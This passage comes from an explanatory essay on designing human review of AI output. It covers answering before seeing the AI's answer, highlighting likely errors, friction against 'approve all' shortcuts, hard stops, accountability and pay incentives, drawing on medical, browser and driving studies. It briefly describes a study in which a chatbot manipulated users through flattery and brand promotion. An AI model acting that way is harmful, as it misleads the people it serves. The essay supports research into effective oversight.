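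The alien puzzles could be solved using only the information on the screen, so anyone who took long enough could find the best medicine. Answering before seeing the AI's answer has worked less well in a task that depends on expert judgement. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Half answered before seeing the AI's classification and could then change their answers, while the other half saw the AI's classification first.

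The 40 trials were split into four blocks of ten, and the AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the on-screen images of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, the true effect of answering first could plausibly be anywhere from a 27-point drop in accuracy to a 2-point gain. The experiment is stronger evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

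The participants' first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed, so participants could still judge the sounds about as well as before. But after seeing the AI disagree, they changed enough right answers to wrong ones that their final accuracy fell below what they had achieved alone.

Confidence may explain why. Participants became less confident in their first answers even though those answers were no worse, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI because the experimenters had told them it was 96% accurate. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

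A simple formula separates the two things that answering first depends on:

catch rate = s × k,

where s is the chance that the reviewer's own answer is right when the AI's is wrong, and k is the chance that the reviewer keeps that right answer after seeing the AI's. If s = 0.8 and k = 0.9, the reviewer catches 72% of errors. If the reviewer loses confidence and k falls to 0.6, the catch rate drops to 48%, although the reviewer is as skilled as before. A confident reviewer who doesn't know the subject, with s = 0.3 and k = 0.9, catches only 27%.

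Answering first gives reviewers an answer of their own, but that answer may be wrong, and they may lack the confidence to stand by it. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, people accepted the system's errors far more often when they had called their own answer a guess. Requiring an answer first should therefore work best for reviewers who know the subject and have good reason to trust their own judgement, unlike a new employee checking an AI advertised as 96% accurate.

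Some errors are also hard to spot in a single case. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, with recommendations from a biased AI. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, all three designs failed to reduce the effect of the AI's bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that a recommendation to treat a patient as dangerous can look reasonable on its own, and the bias becomes obvious only when someone compares that recommendation with those for similar patients from another group.

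Changing what the AI provides may work better here than making people think harder about it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes a 2022 experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental health crises. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions remained unbiased when the AI flagged a feature of the case without recommending an action.

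The flags resemble a partial answer because they gave people information but no decision to adopt. Such a design requires more of the reviewer and may not suit everyone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reviews earlier work which found that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations without recommendations.

### Questions about the AI's work

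A question can point the reviewer to a likely source of error, while a wait only gives them time to think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question with 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps it would take. Before judging the draft, one group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

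The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Combining the two kinds of question did not help further and may have made things worse. Yet participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful. As in the meal experiment, people's opinions of a design poorly predicted how well it protected them, so an organisation that chooses by user survey may end up with a less protective design.

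The agent's assumptions seem a good thing to ask reviewers about, as the aquarium tickets described earlier illustrate. During a 30-second wait, the teacher might have checked the price again, but a question about what the agent had assumed could have led the teacher to the actual problem, which was where the children lived.

Making people write a reply to a warning doesn't necessarily help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. For some participants, a separate program displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. With immediate warnings, they followed 53.7%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly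 different from either other figure.

Each group had only about 30 people, so the written response may have had a small effect in either direction that the experiment missed. Manipulation also differs from an honest error in a draft. Still, the result does not support the idea that friction protects people more when it demands more effort. The warnings also did not clearly make people better at recognising manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never reported a manipulative message, though they could at any time.

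A general warning can help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which telling people about an AI's errors and biases reduced how far they took on its bias. Schlicker and colleagues' participants received nearly the opposite message, because their instructions gave a high accuracy figure for an AI that then failed. In the formula, a warning could raise k by giving reviewers a reason to believe their own answer when it differs from the AI's.

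### Marking what may be wrong

Highlighting goes further than a question by showing the reviewer where to look. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this in a field experiment that Fortune (2024) describes as a response to people's difficulty in spotting errors in AI-generated text. The researchers varied the amount of highlighting in the text and measured how many inaccuracies and omissions participants found and how long they took.

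A moderate amount of highlighting, of two kinds, best balanced care and speed, according to MIT Sloan. People examined the text more carefully than they did with no highlighting, and didn't take much longer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* likewise concludes that labels on possible errors and omissions can direct attention without sacrificing efficiency. Of the six designs, highlighting is therefore the most attractive for a hurried reviewer, who can focus on the doubtful sentences instead of the whole page.

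The weakness of highlighting is that the reviewer depends on the software that chooses what to mark. In an invented example, a draft contains ten errors, and a reviewer without highlighting finds three. With highlighting, the reviewer finds 80% of the marked errors but only 10% of the others, because the lack of marks elsewhere is reassuring. If the software marks seven of the ten errors, the reviewer finds 5.9 on average. If it marks only two, the reviewer finds 2.4, fewer than without highlighting. This is why an organisation should test how many errors its highlighter marks before relying on it.

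A 2026 randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, applied a similar idea to whole answers. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, marked with a traffic-light colour. The ratings were averages from three other language models.

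Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given the additional cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more encouraging results because the participants were qualified doctors and some recommendations contained deliberate errors. The score also covers the three cases with sound recommendations, so it doesn't show how often physicians caught the errors. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

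In the expected-cost model, the traffic light changed q, the perceived chance of an error, for each case. It probably didn't work by making physicians think harder in general. A red light makes a check look worthwhile and a green one makes it look less so, which helps a busy physician decide where to spend time. Like the highlights, the ratings gave people new information, which a wait or an empty answer box doesn't. Ratings from other models will fail when those models share the error, and a green light on a wrong answer could leave the physician worse off than no light.

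### Answering first as practice

Even if answering first takes longer and doesn't improve today's decisions, Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills. Reviewers who only ever approve an AI's work may gradually lose the ability to do that work themselves. In the formula, this would lower s and therefore the catch rate. Answering first might slow that decline.

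A 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, gives this some indirect support. It found that people retained knowledge from an AI's recommendations only when they actively considered them. But learning something new from an AI differs from keeping a skill acquired over years of practice.

Schlicker and colleagues' experiment can't show whether answering before seeing the AI's answer keeps reviewers' skills from fading. Participants who answered first stayed about as accurate on their own throughout the 40 trials, but a doctor's skills would hardly fade in one session. Those who saw the AI's answer first never classified a sound unaided, so the two groups' unaided accuracy can't be compared. A proper test would follow two groups of reviewers for months and then measure how well each worked without AI.

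Practice may also fail to maintain a skill if the feedback is bad. Reviewers who answer first and then see the AI's answer may assume the AI is correct. They learn from a disagreement when the AI is right, but when it is wrong they may learn its error or lose confidence in a sound judgement, as the participants in the heart-sound experiment did. Practice cases with known correct answers would avoid this problem.

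The benefits office could keep its staff in practice without requiring a first answer on every case. Requiring one for all 80 drafts, at seven extra minutes each, would add more than nine hours to a four-hour session. Requiring one for eight drafts would add 56 minutes, which is still a lot for a benefit that nobody has measured.

However, those minutes would also give the office a record of what its officials decided before the AI could influence them. Suppose officials are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26% of cases. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, they will disagree on half. A manager who tracked officials' first answers could notice that change within about a hundred cases, even if every official then switched to the AI's answer.

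## Making review harder to skip

A reviewer can avoid all the questions, waits and empty answer boxes described above by skipping the review. Many people do so when the software allows it. Claude Code users began a quarter of their interactive sessions in bypass mode. An organisation that wants people to keep reviewing can make the bypass harder to use.

Suppose the benefits software has an "approve all" button that signs every remaining draft at once. The agency wants to keep the button for days when payments would otherwise be late, but it doesn't want officials to press it every afternoon. The agency could make the button harder to use in six ways, listed from weakest to strongest.

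| Friction | What the official must do | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Read a message and continue | Ignore the message |
| Extra click | Find and press a second button | Learn the sequence, or save a permanent exception |
| Typed reason | Explain why the drafts can't wait | Enter a stock phrase or random letters |
| Second person's consent | Get a supervisor to agree | Borrow the supervisor's login, or ask whoever always says yes |
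| Temporary lockout | Work without the button for a while after misusing it | Do just enough to avoid triggering the lockout |
| Hard stop | Meet a fixed condition, such as opening every draft | Enter false information, or do the work in another system |

The order is approximate, and real systems combine these forms. Many hospital hard stops, for example, give way if a specialist consents.

Almost all of the evidence comes from other fields, namely web browsers, hospital prescribing and partly automated cars. Pressing "approve all" has a wider effect than ignoring a browser warning, because the official gives up the chance to check dozens of decisions instead of taking a risk with one website.

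### Warnings and extra clicks

Browsers show a full-page warning when a website may be dangerous, and the user can leave or continue. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how users responded to 25.4 million of these warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The table shows the share they clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Fake site that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
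| Connection may not be private | 33.0% | 70.2% |

A warning alone can therefore stop most people, at least when it is usually right. Nearly all the warnings about harmful software and fake sites were correct, but connection warnings often came from a badly configured server rather than an attack, so ignoring them was often reasonable.

Extra clicks made less difference than the designers had expected. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users continued more often. Firefox's connection warning took three clicks, and about 85% of the people who reached the last step confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and that further clicks rarely change their decision. The two browsers had different users and designs, so this comparison can't rule out some effect from the clicks.

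A redesigned connection warning in Chrome had a much larger effect. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) showed it to randomly chosen users. The button for leaving was bright blue, and the link for continuing was plain grey text that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". People turned back 58.3% of the time with the new warning, compared with 30.9% with the old one. With the new wording in the old layout, the rate was only 32.1%, so most of the increase came from the layout.

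The experiment changed the colours and hid the link at the same time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra step. Felt and colleagues estimated from earlier studies that such hurdles produce a gain of 2% to 15%, depending on their complexity. Hiding the link therefore probably caused only part of the improvement.

The redesign did little to help people understand the danger. In a separate survey with two possible answers, 49.2% of those who read the new text correctly identified the threat, about as many as would by guessing. The new layout seems to have made people more cautious without making them better at telling real attacks from false alarms.

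Making reviewers more cautious may be enough for the "approve all" button, because the agency wants nearly everyone to keep reviewing. Using the same layout for a single draft, with a bright "reject" button and a hidden "approve" link, would probably raise both the catch rate and false rejections.

Permanent exceptions can undo measures that make review harder to skip. When Firefox users continued to a site despite the connection warning, a box that saved the exception for future visits was ticked by default. Users unticked it only 21.3% of the time. Akhawe and Felt show how this distorts clickthrough rates with an imaginary user who turns back from one site but visits another nine times. In Chrome, which warned on every visit, the user clicks through nine warnings out of ten. In Firefox, the same user clicks through one out of two, because the saved exception prevents warnings on the other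 eight visits.

The agency would make a similar mistake if it counted how often officials pressed "approve all", because an official who pressed it once and ticked "do this every day" would appear in the log only once. Counting the drafts that took effect unread would show how much review was being skipped, and making such exceptions expire would limit it.

### Warnings people have seen before

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly. The browser data fit this explanation. The most common connection error in Chrome made up 56% of these warnings. Users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, and half of those clicks came within about 1.7 seconds. An expired security certificate, a rarer error, made up 17.6%. Users clicked through it 57.4% of the time, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. But the two errors also mean different things, so repetition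 may not explain the whole difference.

People don't always start ignoring a warning once it becomes familiar. After Chrome adopted the new design for everyone, the share of people who turned back rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. But most users saw at most one connection warning a month, and a developer who answers fifty permission prompts in a session has far more opportunity to stop noticing them.

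Changing a warning's appearance can slow habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found that, over several weeks, people paid less attention to warnings that always looked the same and heeded them less often. The decline was smaller when the appearance varied. In a review queue, though, reviewers work more slowly and make more slips if the buttons keep moving, and irrelevant warnings are still not worth reading when their appearance varies.

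*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which they considered irrelevant. An agency that wants officials to pay attention to a warning on "approve all" should therefore show few other warnings, and show this one only when drafts are likely to contain errors.

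### Typed reasons

Giving a reason for an override takes longer than clicking and leaves a record, but the record may be worthless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override" from a menu, which records who decided but not why.

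Staff typed their own text for fewer than 0.5% of the overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A stricter form might reject strings like these, but it couldn't distinguish a considered sentence from one the user pastes in every time.

People can also accept an alert's advice and then reverse their decision. *A mixed-methods study assessing the performance of a clinical decision support tool* tested an alert that asked clinicians to reconsider testing for a gut infection when the patient had recently taken laxatives, which can cause the same symptoms. Clinicians initially accepted the advice 42.3% of the time, but acceptance fell to 25.4% within five minutes, so about 40% of those who had agreed changed their decision. Habituation doesn't explain this well, because acceptance was lowest when the alert was new. Junior staff often said they overrode the alert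 because of a senior doctor's instructions.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* deals with such reversals by counting a repeat of the same order within 48 hours as an override. The agency would need a similar rule for officials who cancel "approve all" when the warning appears and press it again ten minutes later.

An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai used three levels of friction at the same time. Its software checked prescriptions against fixed rules and flagged 123,914 of them in 2024. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of the flagged prescriptions the hospital stopped.

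| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.9% |

The differences are very large, but the hospital didn't assign the levels at random. It mostly used reminders for doubts about whether a drug suited the diagnosis and warnings for wrong doses, which a doctor can correct in seconds.

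One nasal spray accounts for 15,113 of the 40,877 prescriptions stopped. The ordering software pre-filled a dose of two sprays, meaning two in each nostril. The checking software read this as two in total, which is the right dose for a young child, so it let a double dose through. It flagged two to four of these prescriptions a month until pharmacists corrected the rule in April, then 3,022 in May. If all the spray prescriptions were at the warning level, the hospital stopped about 43% of the other warnings. Before the correction, making warnings harder to skip would not have prevented the double doses, because the software didn't detect the error.

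Requiring doctors to give a reason seems to have worked mainly by making it easier to revise a prescription than to justify it. The hospital stopped only 3% of the prescriptions for which doctors entered a reason.

### Another person's consent

A check is harder to get past when people must speak to a colleague than when they can type a reason into a text box. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system, studied by Procop and colleagues, in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors made the call for only 3% of the alerts. The hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, though this figure doesn't account for the time doctors spent on the phone.

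The call takes a few minutes and requires the doctor to justify the test to someone. That can deter doctors with a good reason for the test as well as those without one, and the 3% figure doesn't distinguish between them.

Some hospitals require another person's approval after weaker measures have failed. *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical centre where an alert about unnecessary tests for C. difficile, a gut infection, had no effect. In 2022 the centre replaced it with a hard stop that only a specialist in antibiotic use could lift.

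Requiring approval protects little if the approver is busy or the person asking can overrule them. In Shanghai, an online pharmacist could review a doctor's reason for a flagged prescription, but pharmacists reviewed only 1.1% of flagged prescriptions. If the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the software issued the prescription by default, and more than a fifth of reviews ran out of time. Doctors rejected 60 of the pharmacists' 220 objections by giving a further reason, and 58 of those 60 prescriptions were issued.

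A supervisor at the benefits agency could end up in the same position as the officials. If 12 officials each ask to use "approve all" five times, the supervisor gets 60 requests a day, most of them reasonable, and will soon be approving them unread. A supervisor who gets tired of being asked may also share a password, and the log would then show that two people had consented when only one had looked.

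### Attention reminders and lockouts in cars

Partly automated cars can steer and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Because these drivers oversee an automated system, the evidence about them is closer to AI review than the browser studies are. However, a driver watches continuously and may have only a second to react, while the benefits official reads one document at a time.

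The car checks for signs of attention, usually force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's eyes. If it detects none, it shows a reminder, then adds sounds, and may finally slow down or switch the automation off. Some cars also lock the driver out of the automation for a time. A Tesla driver who ignores the warnings loses the steering assistance for the rest of the trip, and one who repeatedly ignores them can lose it for about a week.

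Drivers learn what the monitor measures. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla for about a month. With experience, the drivers let fewer reminders escalate because they learned to respond to the first one in time, but they kept doing other things between reminders. The sample was small and covered one make of car. Other drivers have hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand, and in 2018 the US road safety regulator ordered the seller of one such device to stop selling it.

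Officials can also get around review software that measures scrolling or mouse movement. An official who knows that the "approve" button unlocks at the bottom of the page will scroll there without reading. Planting known errors among the drafts makes review harder to fake, because the official has to find the errors.

Lockouts also have to be likely enough to deter misuse. Suppose "approve all" saves an official 40 minutes, and a lockout adds two hours of work. For an official who cares only about time, misusing the button saves time on average unless the chance of a lockout is at least one in three. The lockout should disable only the shortcut, because an official who can't review at all for two hours leaves the queue to colleagues, who then have less time for each draft.

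### Hard stops

The best-known trial of a very strong barrier took place in two Philadelphia hospitals (Strom et al., 2010). It tested ways to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with a common antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take both. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two systems. In one, software blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a method that Penn Medicine describes as deliberately inconvenient, that the patient needed both. In the other, a pharmacist intervened, which was the hospitals' usual procedure.

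Clinicians in the first group dropped the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. But the ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs straight away. None of them came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the other group would be unethical.

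At the rate seen under the usual procedure, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block stopped roughly 85 more. There was one known delay in needed treatment for every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether the benefit outweighed these delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the trial was not designed to measure.

The trial's measure of success was also part of the problem. An order counted as a good outcome if the clinician didn't place it again within ten minutes, whether or not the patient needed the drug, so the delayed patients presumably counted as successes. An agency that judged its hard stop by how rarely officials got past it would likewise count every urgent payment the stop delayed as a success.

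Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in medical records. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, three of the four studies that compared hard stops with weaker alerts favoured hard stops, and the fourth found no difference. None of the studies compared how often hard stops and weaker alerts caused harm, so the Philadelphia delays remain the main warning about hard stops.

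Ten of the studies in the review asked what users thought, and three found that users disliked hard stops enough to work around them. In one hospital, clinicians avoided a form for recording the purpose of chemotherapy because it wouldn't let them continue without an answer, and recording didn't improve. In another, the researchers suspected staff of entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Doctors elsewhere took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this left contradictions in the record.

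Such workarounds can leave an organisation worse off than a weak warning would. An official who ticks "I have compared the payslip" just to get past a hard stop makes an unread draft look checked, whereas ignoring a warning leaves an accurate record that it was ignored. Hospitals where users accepted hard stops had involved those users in the design and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed acceptance to how rarely the stops appeared.

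### When the friction falls on disagreement

In the hospital studies, a person writes an order and software checks it, so requiring a reason to override the software protects the check. When a person reviews an AI's output, the person does the checking. A designer who copies the hospital form would require reviewers to give a reason for overriding the AI, which makes oversight harder.

Suppose the benefits software lets an official sign an AI draft with one click but requires a written reason to reject it. Writing the reason takes three minutes, and on a busy day the official values each minute at 2 units, so rejecting a draft takes time worth 6 units. If a wrong draft took effect, the official would lose only 8 units. An official who thinks a draft is 60% likely to be wrong expects to lose 4.8 units by signing it, which is less than 6, so the official signs. The official will reject a draft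 only when at least 75% sure that it is wrong.

The same form would hardly matter to an official who stood to lose 500, because even a small suspicion would then justify giving up 6. Making disagreement harder therefore does the most damage where reviewers have the least at stake. Fear of blame for departing from a recommendation would make those reviewers even less likely to disagree.

Demanding a reason for every decision would remove the imbalance, but writing 80 reasons at three minutes each would take the entire four-hour session. The agency could instead let officials reject a draft with one click and a choice of category, and collect the details later from whoever corrects it. It could also ask for reasons for a random tenth of approvals. Eight reasons would take 24 minutes, and officials wouldn't know in advance which approvals they would have to explain.

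Reasons for rejection are still useful, since the agency can learn from them what the AI gets wrong. But if reviewers have to give them at the moment of decision, agreeing with the AI takes less effort than rejecting its output.

### Emergencies

Some bypasses are necessary. A family that will lose its home tomorrow can't wait for a supervisor who is on leave. The Philadelphia trial shows that even a block that can be overridden can delay urgent treatment.

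Designers can limit a hard stop to hours when someone is available to lift it. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital block on certain tests for the gut infection that was active only from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. The alert linked to a chat group where clinicians asked for approval. Nobody had to wake a specialist at night, but the block covered only about 30% of the week.

The alternative is to let people skip review at once and examine the case afterwards. Hospitals already do this with confidential records, in a procedure called "break the glass". A doctor who isn't on the patient's team can open the record by declaring an emergency. The system logs the access, and someone later checks whether it was justified. The doctor loses a few seconds, and the prospect of having to explain deters unjustified access.

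For the benefits office, an emergency bypass might release one named draft, alert the supervisor immediately and put the case at the top of the next morning's reviews. It shouldn't switch off review for the rest of the day. Limiting the bypass to one draft also keeps the later checks manageable. If each check takes 15 minutes, checking two emergency releases a week takes half an hour, but checking 40 a day would take ten hours. Nobody would do those checks, and officials would soon realise this.

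A rising number of emergencies may mean that officials are abusing the bypass or that the ordinary process is too slow. Reading the cases should show which. Doughman and colleagues' hospital reviewed about six months of exception requests, looking for patients the hard stop had harmed and staff who hadn't complied with it.

Later review suits reversible actions. The agency can recover an overpayment, at least in part, but it can't recall a letter that has disclosed a claimant's address to a violent former partner. For actions like that, having a second person on call at all hours is safer than logging the action for later review, and the agency has to pay for that person.

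None of this friction should apply to stopping the AI. An official who sees the software sending out wrong decisions needs a single button that halts it, and should not have to give a reason until afterwards.

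## Changing what a reviewer gains or loses by checking

Friction, such as having to open every draft, can stop an official from skipping review, but the official can still skim. In the expected-cost model described earlier, people check when a check is worth more to them than the time it takes. An organisation can therefore make checks quicker, make missed errors matter more to the reviewer, or reduce what the reviewer risks by disagreeing with the AI.

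### Evidence that is quick to check

An explanation of the AI's answer saves time only if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

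In small mazes, seeing the path did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions, since they could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference in medium mazes either. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size. People did no better with the path written as a list of directions ("left, left, up") than with no explanation.

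In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Few real explanations make errors so easy to see. An explanation makes checking quicker only if something in it looks different when the answer is wrong. For example, the benefits software could show the payslip's date beside the year of the claim.

A court experiment tested a similar idea on legal documents for default judgments, in which a court rules for the person suing because the other side hasn't responded. In Los Angeles, court staff review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments in debt cases each year. They spend about four minutes on each case, although the files average 55 pages and the law sets more than a dozen requirements.

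Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. Of the 188 cases, 92 came from a random sample of requests that was not selected by outcome. Six of those 92 had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had rejected none.

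The researchers then built an assistant to assess whether a case meets each requirement. A language model first picks out relevant passages, and the software checks that they appear in the file. The model then writes its recommendation from those passages, with links to the original pages. In a test, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant. They had up to ten minutes per case, and the software by default marked any requirement they hadn't reached as satisfied.

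With the assistant, students' accuracy on each requirement rose from about 88% to 94%, and their average time fell from about 49 seconds to 37. They improved most where they had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. The assistant helped less when students had to do more than find the documents. To check who owned a debt, they had to follow a chain of sales from one company to the next, and both groups caught only three of the six broken chains.

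The evidence on the catch rate is thinner than the evidence on accuracy, because few cases had serious defects.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that the court should have rejected, caught | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Cases where the amount was too high, caught | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Cases without a defect serious enough for rejection, wrongly rejected | 18% | 9% |

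For the most serious defects, d′ rose from about 1.5 to 2.3, so the students seem to have become better at telling bad cases from good ones, not just more inclined to approve. But most of that gain came from fewer false rejections, and one more catch out of 11 could easily be luck.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that students working alone had avoided. All the students with the assistant saw both recommendations and citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so students could have raised their accuracy by agreeing with it without checking. A third group with citations but no recommendations would have helped to separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations. Court staff have only four minutes per case, less than half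 the time the students had, so they might use the citations less.

### Having to answer for the decision

Reviewers have less reason to check if nobody will ask how they reached a decision. Across six experiments, Le and Kunz (*When humans stop thinking*) found that service employees deliberately left AI output unchecked, even when it contained systematic errors, mainly because they were not held accountable for monitoring it.

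In the best-known experiment on this, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000). Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to report. They also followed its wrong advice less often when other instruments contradicted it.

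In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried the same approach on professional pilots in a flight simulator, but making them accountable didn't significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. Perhaps feeling responsible makes people check, or perhaps careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. Professionals may already feel as accountable as an experimenter could make them, in which case announcing a review of their work would add little.

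Accountability may matter most when the automation is poor. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. People who review AI output, by contrast, usually work with a system that is nearly always right.

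Accountability also takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), 40 people worked alongside an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy worked more slowly. If the benefits office asks officials to justify their decisions without lowering their hourly target, they may spend time on explanations instead of checks.

In a 1999 research review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know about it before they decide, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect to explain their reasoning as well as the result. An official who knows that the manager wants a short queue will prepare a defence of quick approvals. It would be better for a colleague from another team to pick two of the day's drafts at random and ask how the official checked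 them.

### Paying people to check

In another experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either $0.01 or $0.50 per correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the AI when the bonus was larger. This supports the expected-cost model, because the mazes and the AI were the same for both bonuses.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), paying raters a bonus for accuracy had no significant effect on their overall accuracy, with or without AI help. Raters without AI help did become more accurate on the items that the AI model had got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, but this result was only just statistically significant. Because those raters saw no AI advice, they can't have improved by resisting bad advice. The bonus seems to have helped them with harder questions, which are also the ones where human review of an AI is most needed.

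Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why even a perfectly informed person may rely on an AI too much. Suppose a person gains γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ to solve a problem alone. Accepting the AI's answer costs no effort. The person does better by accepting it when

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β),

where P(AI) and P(human) are the chances that each is right. If γ and β are both 10 and λ is 2, the last term is 0.1. A person who would be right 88% of the time then accepts the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, because an eight-point gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort. If the stakes rise to 50 each way, the last term falls to 0.02 and the same person solves the problem alone.

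To make up for the effort, the researchers tried paying people extra for right answers they worked out themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images, with an AI's suggestion and confidence level beside each one. One group earned 6p for every right answer. Another earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p if they chose to solve the image themselves. A third group earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for solving images on which the AI's confidence was low.

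| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers, approximately | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

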